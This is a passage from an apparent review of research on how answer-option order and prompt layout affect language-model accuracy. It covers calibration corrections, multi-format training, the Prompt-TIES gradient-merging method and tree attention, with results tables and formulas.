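| Training four times, with new option orders | 67.7% | 9.5 | 1 |
| Training four times, with the same orders | 67.1% | 14.2 | 1 |
| Averaging eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Shortlisting options, then averaging | 68.5% | 0 | 14 to 32 |
| Processing options without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Tree attention, without retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 1 |
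| Tree attention, with training | 67.9% | 0 | 1 |

PriDe made the model less steady, mostly on the three smallest test sets, where a 5% sample is only 10 to 15 questions and gives a poor estimate. On the four larger sets, it changed the loss by less than a point in either direction. Liu, Go and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity came mainly from effects that differ between questions, which no single correction can remove.

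This result is compatible with PriDe's success on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose accuracy depended heavily on where the right answer was. Balanced training data had probably already prevented a strong general preference in the direct-decision model, but the model still lost 10.4 points in the worst case. A constant preference is therefore one cause of order sensitivity, but a lot of sensitivity remains after it is removed.

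Averaging over eight orders reduced the loss considerably but raised average accuracy by only 0.8 points. It also worked less well with long lists. On one set of questions, the remaining loss was 0.1 points with four options and 2.8 with 60. Part of that increase arose because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options, and it is harder to be right in 60 orders than in four. Averaging over every rotation of a 151-option list took almost five seconds per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for a single run.

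### Corrections for layout

Prompt format raises the same question. If a layout only makes one label more likely for every text, subtracting that advantage should make the answers agree across layouts. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a comparison of robustness methods. The comparison covered eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 52 tasks from the collection that FormatSpread had used. The ten formats differed in capitals, separators, spacing and numbering, and the baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

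Batch Calibration, the most successful method, takes a batch of $B$ texts, averages the log-probability of each label $y$ over the batch, and subtracts the average:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log P(y \mid x_i).$$

Batch Calibration subtracts from each label's score that label's average score over a batch of inputs. If a layout adds 0.5 to the log-probability of Positive for every review, the average also rises by 0.5, so the subtraction removes the layout's effect. Contextual calibration works similarly but estimates how much the prompt favors each label from an empty input. Batch Calibration raised average accuracy in all eight models and significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across formats in six, with almost no extra computation.

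The success of such a simple correction suggests that part of the layout effect is a general shift towards certain labels, because the correction shouldn't work if each layout changes the model's judgement in its own complicated way. This fits the view that layout is information, since a layout can make one label a more likely continuation, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that layout usually changes which task the model carries out.

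However, Batch Calibration also assumes that the right answers are spread about evenly across the labels. If most of the reviews in a batch really are positive, Positive gets a high average because the model has judged them correctly, and subtracting that average then penalises correct answers. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making 90% of the examples in every task belong to one category. All the methods got worse, but Batch Calibration declined most and fell behind the ordinary prompt in the average ranking. Some of its accuracy gain on balanced tasks may therefore come from the assumption being true there.

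Averaging probabilities over several layouts reduced the spread significantly in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could drag down the average. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers took a majority vote over layouts instead, because token probabilities might not be available. These larger models were already much steadier, with average spreads of 3.2 and 4.5 points on ten tasks, compared with 16.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Voting reduced their spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points and raised accuracy by only 0.1 points in both models. The uncertainty account predicts this result, because voting mostly settles close decisions.

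Changing the scorer had an even larger effect for some models. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the standard deviation over formats was about 16 points when the researchers required the written answer to match the reference exactly, and about 1.5 points when they compared the probabilities of the options. Average accuracy was also higher with probabilities (66% versus 55%). Seleznyov and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities where possible, since written answers were less stable in all eight models. But exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so the comparison doesn't show that the models' written choices were less stable. Hua and colleagues found the opposite pattern when a capable judge read the replies. Both results support the scoring explanation, because changing the scorer removed most of the variation while the model stayed the same.

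### Training on many formats

If models are sensitive to layout because of what they have learned, training on varied layouts should reduce the effect. Seleznyov and colleagues tried this with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Accuracy rose well above that of the methods without training, as expected, because the models had been trained on labelled examples. But the spread fell significantly in only one of the eight models and rose in another. Adding a penalty for giving different answers in different formats produced worse accuracy and spread than LoRA training alone.

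Training on different types of question has worked better. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each type. A model solved a type if it answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. The robustness score is

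$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{questions solved in all four types}}{\text{questions solved in at least one type}}.$$

Training the 9-billion-parameter GLM4 on all four types raised the share of questions it solved in every type from 12.08% to 19.61%, a 62% increase. Robustness rose by 35%, so the share solved in at least one type must have risen by about 20%. The model became both better at answering the questions and more consistent between types. A similar amount of training on multiple-choice questions alone improved multiple-choice accuracy but left consistency largely unchanged. Rewriting only 30% of the training questions often gave most of the benefit.

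This is good evidence that practice with one type of question doesn't automatically transfer to others. It is weaker evidence about layout, because turning a multiple-choice question into an open one removes the options and changes the task. The gains are also on the four types the model practised, so they don't show whether it would do better on a fifth.

### Prompts that were not in the training data

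*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, examines whether the effect can be removed. Sadrieh trained four base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 other datasets with different tasks and templates. The templates varied in wording and structure, so the results cover more than changes of punctuation.

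The accuracy score measured how much the replies overlapped with the reference answers. Training on a mix of all the templates raised the average score on the new tasks by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with training on one. In the two small models, adding templates also generally made the answers steadier. Some of the benefit therefore carried over, but it was larger on new examples in the templates used for training. The FLAN training described earlier greatly reduced Llama 2's sensitivity to MMLU templates, perhaps partly because it included many similar templates.

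The penalty for inconsistent answers again had mixed results. It gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 its best scores on every measure, but on the new tasks it made both Qwen models less steady and less accurate than training on a single template did. Evidently, a model can learn to treat certain prompts alike without learning to ignore differences between prompts in general.

Sadrieh also examined why training on several templates isn't more effective. During training, a gradient determines how each parameter is adjusted. For 57% of the parameters in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about 20%. The conflicts were strongest in the early layers, which fits the idea that these layers handle the surface of the text. If the gradients from five templates were unrelated,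 at least two would conflict for 94% of the parameters, so the templates mostly agreed.

One remedy, Prompt-TIES, resolves the conflicts in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values to find the dominant direction.
3. It averages only the values that point in that direction.

If the changes from three templates are 3, 1 and −2, ordinary averaging gives 0.67 and Prompt-TIES gives 2. In the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a variant that removes values at random roughly halved the variation in a single question's score compared with the other training methods. Accuracy fell somewhat in Llama but not in Qwen. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained all the weights of the small models but used LoRA for the large ones, so the difference could come from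 model size or from the use of LoRA.

Even in the small models, the gap between the best and worst templates hardly changed. Across all training runs, about 54% of the variation on individual questions came from different templates suiting different questions, rather than from some templates being better overall. Sadrieh takes this to mean that choosing or reweighting templates can't solve the problem.

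That doesn't rule out a simple bias. One template could push every answer towards Positive and another towards Negative. The first would do better on positive reviews and the second on negative ones, so their overall accuracy could be equal even though many individual answers change. Subtracting each template's preference would then remove the whole effect. So we can't tell from the 54% whether the dependence is spread through the model or is a shift that Batch Calibration could correct.

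### Hiding the order from the model

A more direct solution is to change the model so that it has no information about the order of the options. Tree attention does this by processing the options as separate branches that all start from the question. It makes two changes:

- Every option starts at the same position number. If the question ends at position 12, all four options start at 13.
- The tokens of an option can use the question and earlier tokens of the same option, but not the other options.

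A final token then attends to the question and all the options, so the model can compare them. Attention sums contributions from other tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Since the branches contain no information about which option came first, the scores are the same in every order.

When Liu, Go and colleagues trained the direct-decision model with tree attention, its average accuracy was 67.9%, the same as with ordinary attention. Its worst-case accuracy rose from 57.5% to match that average, because the model now gave the same answer in every order. Each training step took about 20% longer, but answering short questions took hardly any extra time. A version with 4 billion parameters reached 74.3%, so the method also works in a somewhat larger model.

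The unchanged average accuracy supports the uncertainty account. If the order effect had been making the model miss questions it could otherwise answer correctly, removing the effect should have raised accuracy. Instead, the model became consistent and was right about as often as before, as expected if it now broke ties in a fixed way.

Adding tree attention to the finished model without retraining is the more revealing experiment. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, even though the model had never processed options this way. The model can probably judge each option well enough from the question and the option itself, while earlier options in the list disturb that judgement in ways that differ from question to question. This explains the results better than a separable preference for certain positions, which PriDe should have removed. It also explains them better than the idea that order is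 essential to the model's judgement, since hiding the order without retraining should then have lowered accuracy much more. The disagreement between the two cycles in the rounded Qwen model also suggests that the disturbance varies by question.

Also hiding the question while the model processes each option was much more harmful. That design is also unaffected by order, but its average accuracy was 60.5%. On questions of the form "Which of these is NOT...", it scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. The model evidently needs access to the question when it processes each option, but not to the other options.

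Training with shuffled options had a smaller effect. After four passes through the data, with the options in a new order each time, the worst-case loss was 9.5 points, barely below the original 10.4. Four passes with fixed orders increased the loss to 14.2, so shuffling helped compared with the same amount of ordinary training. Repeating the examples seems to have caused overfitting, which cancelled most of the benefit.

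*Maya a1* describes a similar comparison for Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that scores options without writing text. The released model changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when the options moved. The researchers then trained it further on 2,818 examples in three ways:

| Version | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Further training, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
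| Further training, shuffled options | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Further training, options in parallel | 0.5% | 86.0% |

More than three quarters of the improvement with shuffled options also appeared without shuffling, as the model became better at the tasks. This again fits the uncertainty account. The absolute figures may be unreliable, because the researchers trained the models they tested, and a language model wrote and labelled both the training and test questions. The comparison between the three trained versions is more reliable, since all three used the same examples.

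These results come from models that score a supplied list of options, so they don't show how well tree attention would work in a chatbot that reasons in writing. Tree attention also prevents an option that refers to others, such as "All of the above", from using the rest of the list, so only the final token can make the connection. The trained model still scored 62.4% on MMLU, the same as with ordinary attention, so any overall loss on that test must have been small.

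Prompt format has no obvious equivalent of tree attention. A model can process answer options side by side because they are interchangeable, but separators and line breaks are part of the text that all later tokens build on. Software can remove the variation by converting every prompt to one standard layout, but someone still has to choose that layout, and the best choice can differ from model to model.
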